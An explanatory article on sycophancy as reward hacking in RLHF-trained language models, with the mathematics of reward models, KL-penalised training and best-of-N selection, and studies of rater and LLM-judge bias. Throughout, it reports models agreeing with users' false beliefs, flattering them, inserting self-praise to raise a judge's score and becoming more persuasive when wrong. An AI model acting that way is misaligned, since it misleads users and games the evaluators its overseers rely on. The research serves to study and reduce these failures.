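# Sycophancy and self-reinforcing feedback as reward hacking in language models trained against an evaluator

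## How a language model is trained against an evaluator

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. It can arise unintentionally late in training, after the model has learned to predict text, when developers adjust it so that its replies earn higher scores from a person or a program that stands in for people. This training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the evaluator gives high scores to poor replies, training can raise the model's scores without improving its replies, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

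*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." One reply tells the user that they are basically right and that the body converts muscle tissue into fat. Another answers No and explains that a person who eats too little may lose muscle because protein breaks down, which is a different process. An evaluator gives each reply a numerical score. If the false, agreeing reply scores higher, training will make replies like it more frequent.

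### The training loop

The model in training is the generator, also known as the policy. For any prompt it defines a probability distribution over replies, so the same question about muscle might draw agreement on some occasions and correction on others. Training shifts those probabilities by repeating four steps:

1. The developer draws a prompt from a dataset.
2. The generator samples one or more replies to it.
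3. The evaluator scores each reply.
4. An optimisation algorithm changes the generator's parameters slightly, so that high-scoring replies become more probable and low-scoring ones less.

When the scores come from human judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how it differs from the reinforcement learning that teaches a program to play a game. The reply usually has no effect on which prompt comes next, and the evaluator normally gives one score to the whole reply instead of scoring each part. The single score matters for sycophancy because, if a reply about muscle is warm and fluent but wrong, the reward for warmth and fluency also applies to the false sentence.

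The loop starts from a model that can already write. OpenAI's training method for InstructGPT became the standard around the launch of ChatGPT. Developers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They then collected human comparisons of replies to 33,000 prompts and ran the loop on 31,000 prompts. Lambert reports that leading models by 2026 go through many such rounds, with several training methods in sequence.

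### Four kinds of evaluator

A game's rules specify how to score it, but no comparable rule exists for scoring the helpfulness of an answer to a health question. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is why developers stopped trying to write reward functions by hand for such tasks and began asking people to compare outputs.

A human rater is the most direct evaluator, but people are too slow and expensive to score every reply in a training run. Instead, raters usually compare a limited number of replies in advance, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply a rater would prefer. The reward model then scores replies during training.

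Developers can also prompt an existing language model to act as the evaluator instead of fitting a reward model. They typically instruct this LLM judge to compare two answers impartially, explain its reasoning and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject that LLM judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests built for reward models, but cost less to set up and are widely used. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a generator trained on an AI judge is fitting another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

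The last kind of evaluator is the model being trained. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies self-rewarding training, in which one set of parameters both writes the answers and scores them. Every training update therefore changes the evaluator too.

For mathematics and code, developers often use a program as the evaluator, such as a unit test or a proof checker. These checks are harder to game with flattery, but they cover little of what people ask a chat assistant.

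### From comparisons to a score

A rater who compares two replies produces a choice, whereas the loop needs a number. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y$ to another reply $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

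$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The same formula can estimate the difference in scores from raters' choices. If raters chose the agreeing reply about muscle in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting scores would put that reply one point above the correction.

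In practice the reward model is itself a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number at the end of the reply. For each comparison, with $y_c$ the reply the rater chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is small (0.31) when the chosen reply already scores one point higher than the other and large (1.31) when it scores one point lower. Over many thousands of comparisons, the adjustments push the scores towards the raters' choices. The loss has no term for whether muscle turns into fat. Truth affects the score only through the raters' choices, and raters have reasons to choose agreement that have little to do with truth.

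As Lambert stresses, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies to the same prompt. Research on sycophancy therefore measures a reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing replies minus the average reward of correcting ones. The Bradley-Terry formula also rests on an assumption about how people choose, and real choices may not fit it. For instance, raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

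### How hard to push

With a reward model in place, developers could simply train the generator to score as high as possible. They rarely do. The reward model has seen a limited range of text, and a generator that drifts far from that range can find strings that score well for no good reason. The standard objective therefore charges a price for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

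Here $\pi$ is the generator in training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a fixed copy of the model it started from. The first term is the average score of the replies that $\pi$ samples for prompt $x$. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ over replies $y$ sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi$ matches $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and grows as $\pi$ favours replies that $\pi_{\text{base}}$ rarely produces.

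$\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure. Suppose the starting model splits its output evenly between two replies, and one scores a point higher. Under the best trade-off, the model produces the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 5$. Sources define $\beta$ in opposite ways. The formula above follows Shapira and colleagues, for whom a larger $\beta$ means more pressure. Lambert and many others multiply the penalty by $\beta$ instead of dividing by it, so a larger value holds the generator closer to its starting point.

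Developers can also apply pressure without changing the generator's parameters. In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N replies to a prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. N controls the strength of the pressure, as $\beta$ does in training, because a larger sample is more likely to include rare, high-scoring replies. A kind of reply that the generator writes once in 100 attempts has a 47% chance of appearing at least once among 64. If developers then fine-tune the generator on the winning replies, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, and the selection changes the generator's parameters.

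### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They distinguish the true reward, which is what the designer wants, from the proxy reward that training uses. Hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is very strict, since they prove that across all possible stochastic policies it holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. The result shows when hacking is possible, but not whether a given training run will lead to it.

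A definition of that kind needs a threshold below which performance counts as poor. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the true reward achieved by a base policy, the behaviour in place before optimisation. The proxy must track the true reward reasonably well under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy achieved. In one example, a traffic controller maximises average speed. Autonomous cars learn to block the on-ramps, so vehicles on the highway flow freely while those on the ramps stand still.

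Many writers use "reward hacking" more broadly, for any rise in the evaluator's score that brings no improvement in what the score was meant to measure. This broader sense suits language models better, since a generator can raise its score by padding its answers or adding compliments without making the substance better or worse. In either sense, reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Lambert's *Lecture 9* explains that a generator that has hacked its reward scores better on new prompts too. Testing on new prompts with the same evaluator therefore will not expose the fault, which lies in what the score measures.

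### When agreement is sycophancy

Agreeing with a user is often right. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions that a reply must meet to count as sycophantic. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a claim to expertise, the reply must shift towards that cue, and the shift must compromise accuracy, scrutiny of premises, calibration or needed correction. Comforting a distressed user is not sycophantic if it distorts nothing, and neither is changing an answer after new evidence. A reply can be sycophantic without containing a false sentence, for example if it builds on a doubtful premise without examining it.

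Experiments need something easier to count. Shapira and colleagues restrict themselves to prompts that convey a false belief and define the sycophancy of a generator as its average agreement on them:

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}$ is the set of such prompts, and $A(x,y)$ runs from 0 for a reply that does not endorse the belief to 1 for one that fully does. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic praise from sycophantic agreement. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a reply that repeats the 5 is sycophantic agreement, whereas repeating a correct answer of 6 is genuine agreement. "You are fantastic" is sycophantic praise in both cases. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) finds no clear line between sycophancy and ordinary personalisation.

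A generator can also agree with a user's false guess because of plain error rather than sycophancy. For example, it may say that muscle turns into fat because its training text contained that claim. To tell the two apart, researchers can ask the same question without the user's guess. If the generator gives the wrong answer just as often, the guess had no influence and the generator is merely mistaken. Most tests of sycophancy work this way, comparing replies to a neutral prompt with replies to the same prompt plus a user's opinion.

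Whether sycophancy is also reward hacking depends on what the score was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues class it as a form of reward hacking. Shapira and colleagues describe it as a feature of the preferences themselves, which a reward model can reproduce quite faithfully. The two views are compatible. If the score was meant to predict raters' approval, gaining approval by agreeing is not reward hacking. If it was meant to measure accurate and useful help, as it usually is, then a higher score without better help is reward hacking, however well the reward model fits its raters. Sycophancy that a model learned from its original training text, before any evaluator scored it, is not reward hacking.

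### One-way training and loops

In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed while the generator trains. The evaluator shapes the generator without being changed in return, so it keeps any biases it started with. This is enough to produce sycophancy, since a frozen reward model that favours the agreeing reply about muscle will keep favouring it through every update.

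A feedback loop forms when the generator's outputs change the evaluator or the data used to train it. In self-rewarding training, this happens because the generator and evaluator share parameters. It can also happen through users, when developers release a model, collect reactions to its replies and use them to train the next reward model. In such a loop, an error in the evaluator can change the generator in ways that make the evaluator worse.

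Zhu and colleagues separated the immediate harm of bad labels from the harm caused by the feedback loop. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on its own safety judgments, after corrupting some of them so that they matched a stronger outside model's only 72.1% of the time. One version kept judging itself as it trained, while a control used a frozen judge. Both went through a matched first update, so both included the immediate harm of the bad labels. By the third iteration, answer quality had fallen by a further 12.8 points in the self-judging version and 0.1 in the control, which means that nearly all the later damage came from the loop. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) makes a similar distinction for image models, between exploiting a fixed judge and changing the judge itself.

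Training against a flawed evaluator can teach a model to agree, as in the question about muscle. It can also teach the model a stock reply, when some wording scores well whatever the prompt. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on models that simulate the environments in which software agents work, describes a mild form in which a generator can learn to insert phrases praising its own output. These phrases raise an LLM judge's score without making the simulation more faithful. In the extreme, the generator gives every prompt the same answer. A third outcome is that wrong answers become more convincing. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that RLHF can make models more persuasive, so that human evaluators accept incorrect responses more often.

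## Why evaluators approve of agreement

A reward model learns its scoring from people's choices, so if it scores the false reply about muscle above the correction, those choices are the first place to look for a cause.

### What raters chose

Before 2023, the evidence for sycophancy came mainly from artificial tests in which a user stated a particular view. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more ordinary tasks. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When users responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote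 a famous poem when analysing it, although they could name the right poet when asked.

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers turned to the feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the reply matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature contributed to the choices:

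$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ favours reply A, −1 if it favours reply B and 0 if it favours neither, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in scores computed from human-readable features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

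Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a rater's choice, though not always the strongest. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. A change of that size would turn an even split into 56 to 44, a lead of 0.24 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so a reply that flattered a false belief lost some of what it gained by agreeing.

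Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with the misconception to replies that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that margin may reflect polish, since the bare corrections explained nothing and the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the user's error usually scored above the agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing replies still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

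Optimising against the same reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection made one model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or misattribution, but Claude 2 became more likely to give biased feedback and repeat users' misattributions during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed too.

When users are right, evaluators have good reason to prefer replies that agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three datasets: HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had analysed; Chatbot Arena, which gathers votes from people comparing two models' replies on a public website; and Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries to study differences in values. A language model graded each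 reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
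| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The most common result in all three datasets was a tie. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like agreement and models learn to flatter from them. That conclusion is fair for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, however, the preference for agreement was far stronger on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones, and a model trained on that pattern would learn sycophancy. Rewarding agreement with correct users also carries some risk, because a reward model trained on many such examples may learn to reward agreement itself. The audit examined labels but did not train models on them, so it does not show how much of this a reward model would learn.

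### When the rater is the person being agreed with

Much of this evidence comes from people judging factual claims or other people's conversations. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what happens when the reply is about the rater's own conduct. They use the term "social sycophancy" for a model affirming users' actions, perspectives or self-image, whether or not it accepts any factual claim.

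They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The prompts were 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several open models, were tested between March and August 2025 and have since been superseded.

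The paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but this figure appears to be in percentage points. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the chart gives each model's difference from that rate, which averages 48. Adding 48 points to 39% gives about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 48% would give about 58%. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero by design and the models' rate was 51%, so a relative increase cannot be calculated. On the harmful actions, the models' rate was 47%. The average of 48, 51 and 47 rounds to 49. The chart gives no human baseline for the harmful actions, so the combined figure measures the models' excess over people only if people would have endorsed none of those actions.

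These rates also exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. Excluding them left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions for the median model. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also counted clear endorsements as a share of all replies. By that measure, two of the 11 models (Mistral-7B and Qwen) endorsed users' actions less often than people did on the advice questions.

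Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how people respond to such replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers instructed to side with or against them.

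Participants rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeing model more and, in the live chats, were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The same chats left them 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. If the advice was meant to help people handle conflict well, the ratings favored the worse advice. Few participants seem to have noticed the model's bias toward agreement. In written reflections, 7% of those who used the agreeing model described it as objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8% among those who used the disagreeing one.

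The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chats, the disagreeing model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most useful criticism. A dislike of condemnation may therefore explain part of the difference in ratings. Each participant also rated one model instead of choosing between two replies, so the results do not include the win rates that a reward model learns from.

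### From choices to a reward gap

For a single prompt that conveys a false belief, Shapira and colleagues derive how strongly raters must lean towards agreement before a reward model scores it above correction. Only mixed pairs, in which the rater chooses between an agreeing reply $y_1$ and a correcting reply $y_0$, provide information about whether agreement should outscore correction. Comparing two agreeing replies, or two corrections, only helps to rank replies of the same kind.

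Their measure of raters' bias is an average over mixed pairs:

$$B_F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[F^{-1}\big(P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)\big)\Big]$$

$P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. $F$ takes the place of $\sigma$ in the Bradley-Terry formula, and $F^{-1}$ converts that probability into the difference in scores that would explain the raters' choices. When $F$ is $\sigma$, $F^{-1}(p)$ is the log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so an agreeing reply that wins 73% of its comparisons contributes about $1$ and one that wins 27% contributes about $-1$. The averages are over the replies the generator would write before this training.

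Theorem 4 of the paper covers the case in which some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices exactly. Writing $\Delta^{\text{mean}}(x)$ for the reward gap on prompt $x$, it states that

$$\Delta^{\text{mean}}(x) > 0 \iff B_F(x) > 0$$

The reward model scores agreement above correction on average exactly when the mixed-pair bias is positive. If the scores fit perfectly, the difference $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)$ equals $F^{-1}\big(P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)\big)$ for every mixed pair. Averaging both sides shows that the reward gap equals $B_F(x)$.

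Raters who usually prefer agreement can still produce a negative gap, because the gap is an average of log-odds, which grow without limit as a result approaches certainty. Suppose the generator writes ten equally likely agreeing replies about muscle and one correction. Nine of the agreeing replies beat the correction 60% of the time, and each contributes 0.41 to the average's sum. The tenth also recommends a dangerous crash diet and loses 99% of the time, contributing −4.60. Raters choose agreement in 54% of all mixed comparisons, but the average is −0.09, so the reward model will on average score correction higher.

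The reward gap can also be positive when raters usually prefer the truth, if most agreeing replies lose narrowly but one is so appealing that it almost always wins. A count of how often agreement wins is therefore a poor guide to the reward gap. The audits of preference data report such counts, pooled across many prompts and all pairs of replies, so their percentages do not translate directly into $B_F$.

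Real choices rarely fit a set of scores exactly. Theorem 5 allows for this in the Bradley-Terry case:

$$\Delta^{\text{mean}}(x) \;\geq\; B_{\text{BT}}(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

$B_{\text{BT}}$ is the bias measured in log-odds, and $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs. All the probabilities must lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, so $\delta$ limits how lopsided a pair can be. With an average error of two percentage points and no pair more lopsided than 90 to 10, any bias above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. A bias of 0.22 would mean, for example, that raters choose agreement about 56% of the time in every mixed pair. If some pairs are as lopsided as 99 to 1 and the error is the same, the threshold rises to about 2.0, which corresponds to choosing agreement about 88% of the time. Below the threshold, the theorem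 does not determine the sign of the gap.

Both results assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any scores. Actual reward models meet neither condition, so Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in public reward models. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and the agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

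Measuring $B_F$ in an existing dataset would first require sorting the replies by agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a way to do this. Claude Sonnet 5 read each prompt with both replies in random order, without being told which one the dataset marked as preferred, and rated each reply's agreement on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. If a prompt conveyed no stance, both replies received 0.5.

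### Why the bias can favour both sides

Preference data might also carry a political or factual slant, in which raters favour the same answer whoever asks. $B_F$ instead measures a bias that depends on the prompt. Suppose one user writes that rent control lowers rents and another writes that it raises them. If raters choose the endorsing reply 60% of the time in each case, $B_F$ is 0.41 for both prompts. An auditor who counted only how often the winning replies said that rent control lowers rents would find the data balanced. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side does not cancel this bias, because the reward model takes the prompt as input and can still learn to reward whichever answer the user already holds.

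Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters might favor agreement. Raters may like replies that support the user or save the user from embarrassment, even when they do not share the user's belief. Or they may prefer replies that match their own beliefs. A rater who, like the user, thinks that muscle turns into fat will mark down the correction because they believe it is wrong.

The explanations predict different patterns. Raters who like supportive replies would favour agreement with the user on either side of the rent-control question. Raters who judge replies by their own opinions would favour agreement only with users who share those opinions. If such raters were drawn at random, their ratings would on the whole favour agreement with users who hold the majority opinion and penalise agreement with other users. But if users label replies to their own prompts, the rater always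 shares the user's opinion, so agreement is rewarded on both sides.

This last case leads Shapira and colleagues to conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when trained on author-coupled labels, where the person who supplied the prompt also judges the replies, than on labels from independent raters. The ratings users give inside a chat product are author-coupled. If they are right, developers should not rely on people to label the replies to their own prompts.

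Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly. The large preference for agreement on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is compatible with it, since voters there compare replies to their own questions. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the replies and the instructions to raters, and any of these differences could explain the contrast. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, participants also rated replies to their own prompts, but there were no independent raters for comparison. A clean test would show the same pairs of replies to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, then train a separate reward model on each group's choices.

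Having people other than the user rate replies would probably not remove the whole bias. In the experiment on misconceptions, the crowdworkers were not the users who held the false beliefs, but they still sometimes preferred the reply that agreed with those beliefs. Some may have shared the belief, and others may have found a well-written falsehood convincing. Outside raters may also prefer supportive replies in general.

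### Judges that are language models

Shapira and colleagues suggest that their analysis supports replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models, which need not inherit annotators' biases. An LLM judge has no feelings to protect and no stake in the user's argument, but it may well have been trained on human text and human preferences, and tests of such judges have also found leniency.

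In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs that students had submitted for 69 school assignments. The same models then served as validators, classifying each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five of the models, and labels for a sixth already existed. Against these labels, most validators recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but generally less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The invalid feedback they accepted included suggestions that would not work and comments on code that the student had never written.

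Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A validator that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time, while one that recognised exactly 96% of valid and 25% of invalid feedback would be right only 90.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also recognised the least valid feedback, 83.8%. It seems to have been stricter overall rather than much better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

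Combining the validators helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of invalid feedback, and rejecting any item that at least four of the 14 validators marked invalid caught 30.9%. Jain and colleagues did much better at estimating the overall share of valid feedback from each model. They used human labels to correct for the validators' leniency, and their largest error was 1.2 percentage points. That correction suits a benchmark, but it cannot supply the score for each reply that training needs, because it adjusts a total without identifying which items are wrong.

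Jain and colleagues call this pattern agreeableness, but it differs from sycophancy because their validators agreed with the feedback they were given, and no user had expressed an opinion. Leniency alone would not make a judge favour agreement with users. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of true corrections and 75% of false agreeing replies, and each acceptance earns one point. The reward gap between agreeing and correcting is then −0.21, compared with −1 for a perfect judge. Training would still favour correction, but only about a fifth as strongly. A judge's instructions can also give it a preference for agreeable replies, which could then make training favour agreement.

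Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested that possibility. They chose 20 values likely to make a judge reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. The rubric for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position", and the one for social harmony rewarded those that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also made an opposite rubric for each value. They then trained separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with a judge following each rubric.

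After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the 20 value-promoting rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end. Training with a judge given neutral instructions produced a rate of 37.9%. The effect is modest, given that the researchers had picked the values to produce it, and among 20 values chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. The experiment shows that AI feedback can reintroduce the bias through a harmless-looking instruction, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

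Instructions can also make an evaluator favor less sycophantic replies. When Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation, the reward model behind Claude 2 selected less sycophantic replies. Without the request, the reward model's choice endorsed the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an evaluator that always preferred the truth. Both chose among 4,096 replies from a model prompted to be sycophantic.

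Using a stronger judge, or taking several votes from the same one, may not remove the remaining bias. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested both remedies on other biases, such as favouring a reply for its position or length. More accurate judges were less biased, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two replies swapped places. Repeated votes added little because a judge tended to repeat its own errors. On one benchmark, the smallest judge scored 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. Yang and colleagues did not measure bias towards agreement with users, but voting could reduce it only if the judge's errors varied between votes, and a rubric that rewards validation would push every vote in the same direction.

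## How the gradient amplifies a small preference for agreement

A reward model that scores agreement slightly above correction affects the generator only through training, which moves the generator towards higher-scoring replies over thousands of steps. The simplest case has one prompt and two replies.

### A single update

Suppose the generator has only two replies to the question about muscle, and gives the agreeing one with probability $p$. Write $p = \sigma(\theta)$, so that $\theta$, the one parameter training can adjust, is the log-odds of agreement. If the agreeing reply earns $r_1$ and the correction earns $r_0$, the reward gap is $\Delta = r_1 - r_0$ and the expected reward is

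$$J(\theta) = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0 = r_0 + p\,\Delta$$

The slope of $\sigma$ at $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \Delta\,p(1-p)$$

Each update adds a small multiple of this gradient to $\theta$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive as long as the generator sometimes gives each reply, so the direction of the update depends only on the sign of $\Delta$. Any positive $\Delta$ makes agreement more likely at every update.

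This happens even if nobody knows $\Delta$. The algorithm samples a reply and multiplies its reward by the gradient of that reply's log-probability, which is $1-p$ for the agreeing reply and $-p$ for the correction. The average of this product is $p(1-p)\,r_1 - (1-p)\,p\,r_0$, which is again $\Delta\,p(1-p)$.

Agreement grows fastest when the generator agrees half the time. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at 50% agreement, 0.21 at 30% and 0.01 at 1%, because a generator that rarely agrees gives the evaluator few agreeing replies to reward. With the gap and the learning rate fixed, going from 1% to 50% takes about 30 times as many updates as going from 30% to 50%. If the gap $\Delta$ is ten times smaller, reaching any given level takes ten times as many updates.

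Nothing in the formula stops the probability of agreement from rising all the way to 100%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to the goal of maximising expected reward. The KL penalty opposes that pressure but doesn't remove it.

### Where the KL penalty stops the climb

With the penalty included, and $\theta_0$ as the starting log-odds, the gradient becomes

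$$p(1-p)\left[\Delta - \frac{\theta-\theta_0}{\beta}\right]$$

The second term pulls the generator back, and the pull strengthens as $\theta$ moves away from $\theta_0$. The two terms balance at $\theta = \theta_0 + \beta\Delta$. Training therefore adds $\beta\Delta$ to the log-odds of agreement, which multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta\Delta}$:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{\beta\Delta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

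A generator that agrees 30% of the time has odds of agreeing of 3 to 7, or 0.43. With a one-point gap, training at $\beta = 2$ multiplies those odds by 7.4, which brings agreement to 76%. At $\beta = 5$ the factor is 148 and agreement reaches 98%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point gap corresponds to raters who choose agreement 73% of the time, so in both cases the trained generator is more one-sided than the raters.

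A weaker preference can give the same result when $\beta$ is larger, because only the product $\beta\Delta$ matters. If raters choose agreement in 55% of comparisons, the implied gap $\Delta$ is 0.2. That gap raises agreement from 30% to 54% at $\beta = 5$ and to 96% at $\beta = 20$.

For any number of replies, the exact solution is

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

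where $Z_x(\beta)$ is the average of $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ over the starting model's replies, and makes the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines, with $\beta$ defined the other way round. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero shows that the log-probability of each reply must equal its starting value plus $\beta r$, up to a constant shared by all replies. The solution is an ideal. As Shapira and colleagues note, practical algorithms such as PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, come close to it only near convergence and with a flexible enough model.

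Best-of-N selection can be even more one-sided. If every agreeing reply scores above every correction, a correction wins only when all N samples are corrections. For the generator that agrees 30% of the time, the chance that an agreeing reply wins is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, with four samples and $1 - 0.7^{16}$, or 99.7%, with sixteen. Even a gap of a thousandth of a point gives the same result, because selection depends only on which score is highest.

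### When scores vary within each kind of reply

In practice some corrections score well and some agreeing replies score badly. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues covers this case. For any bounded measure $g(x,y)$ of a reply, such as whether it endorses a false belief,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z_x(\beta)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)$$

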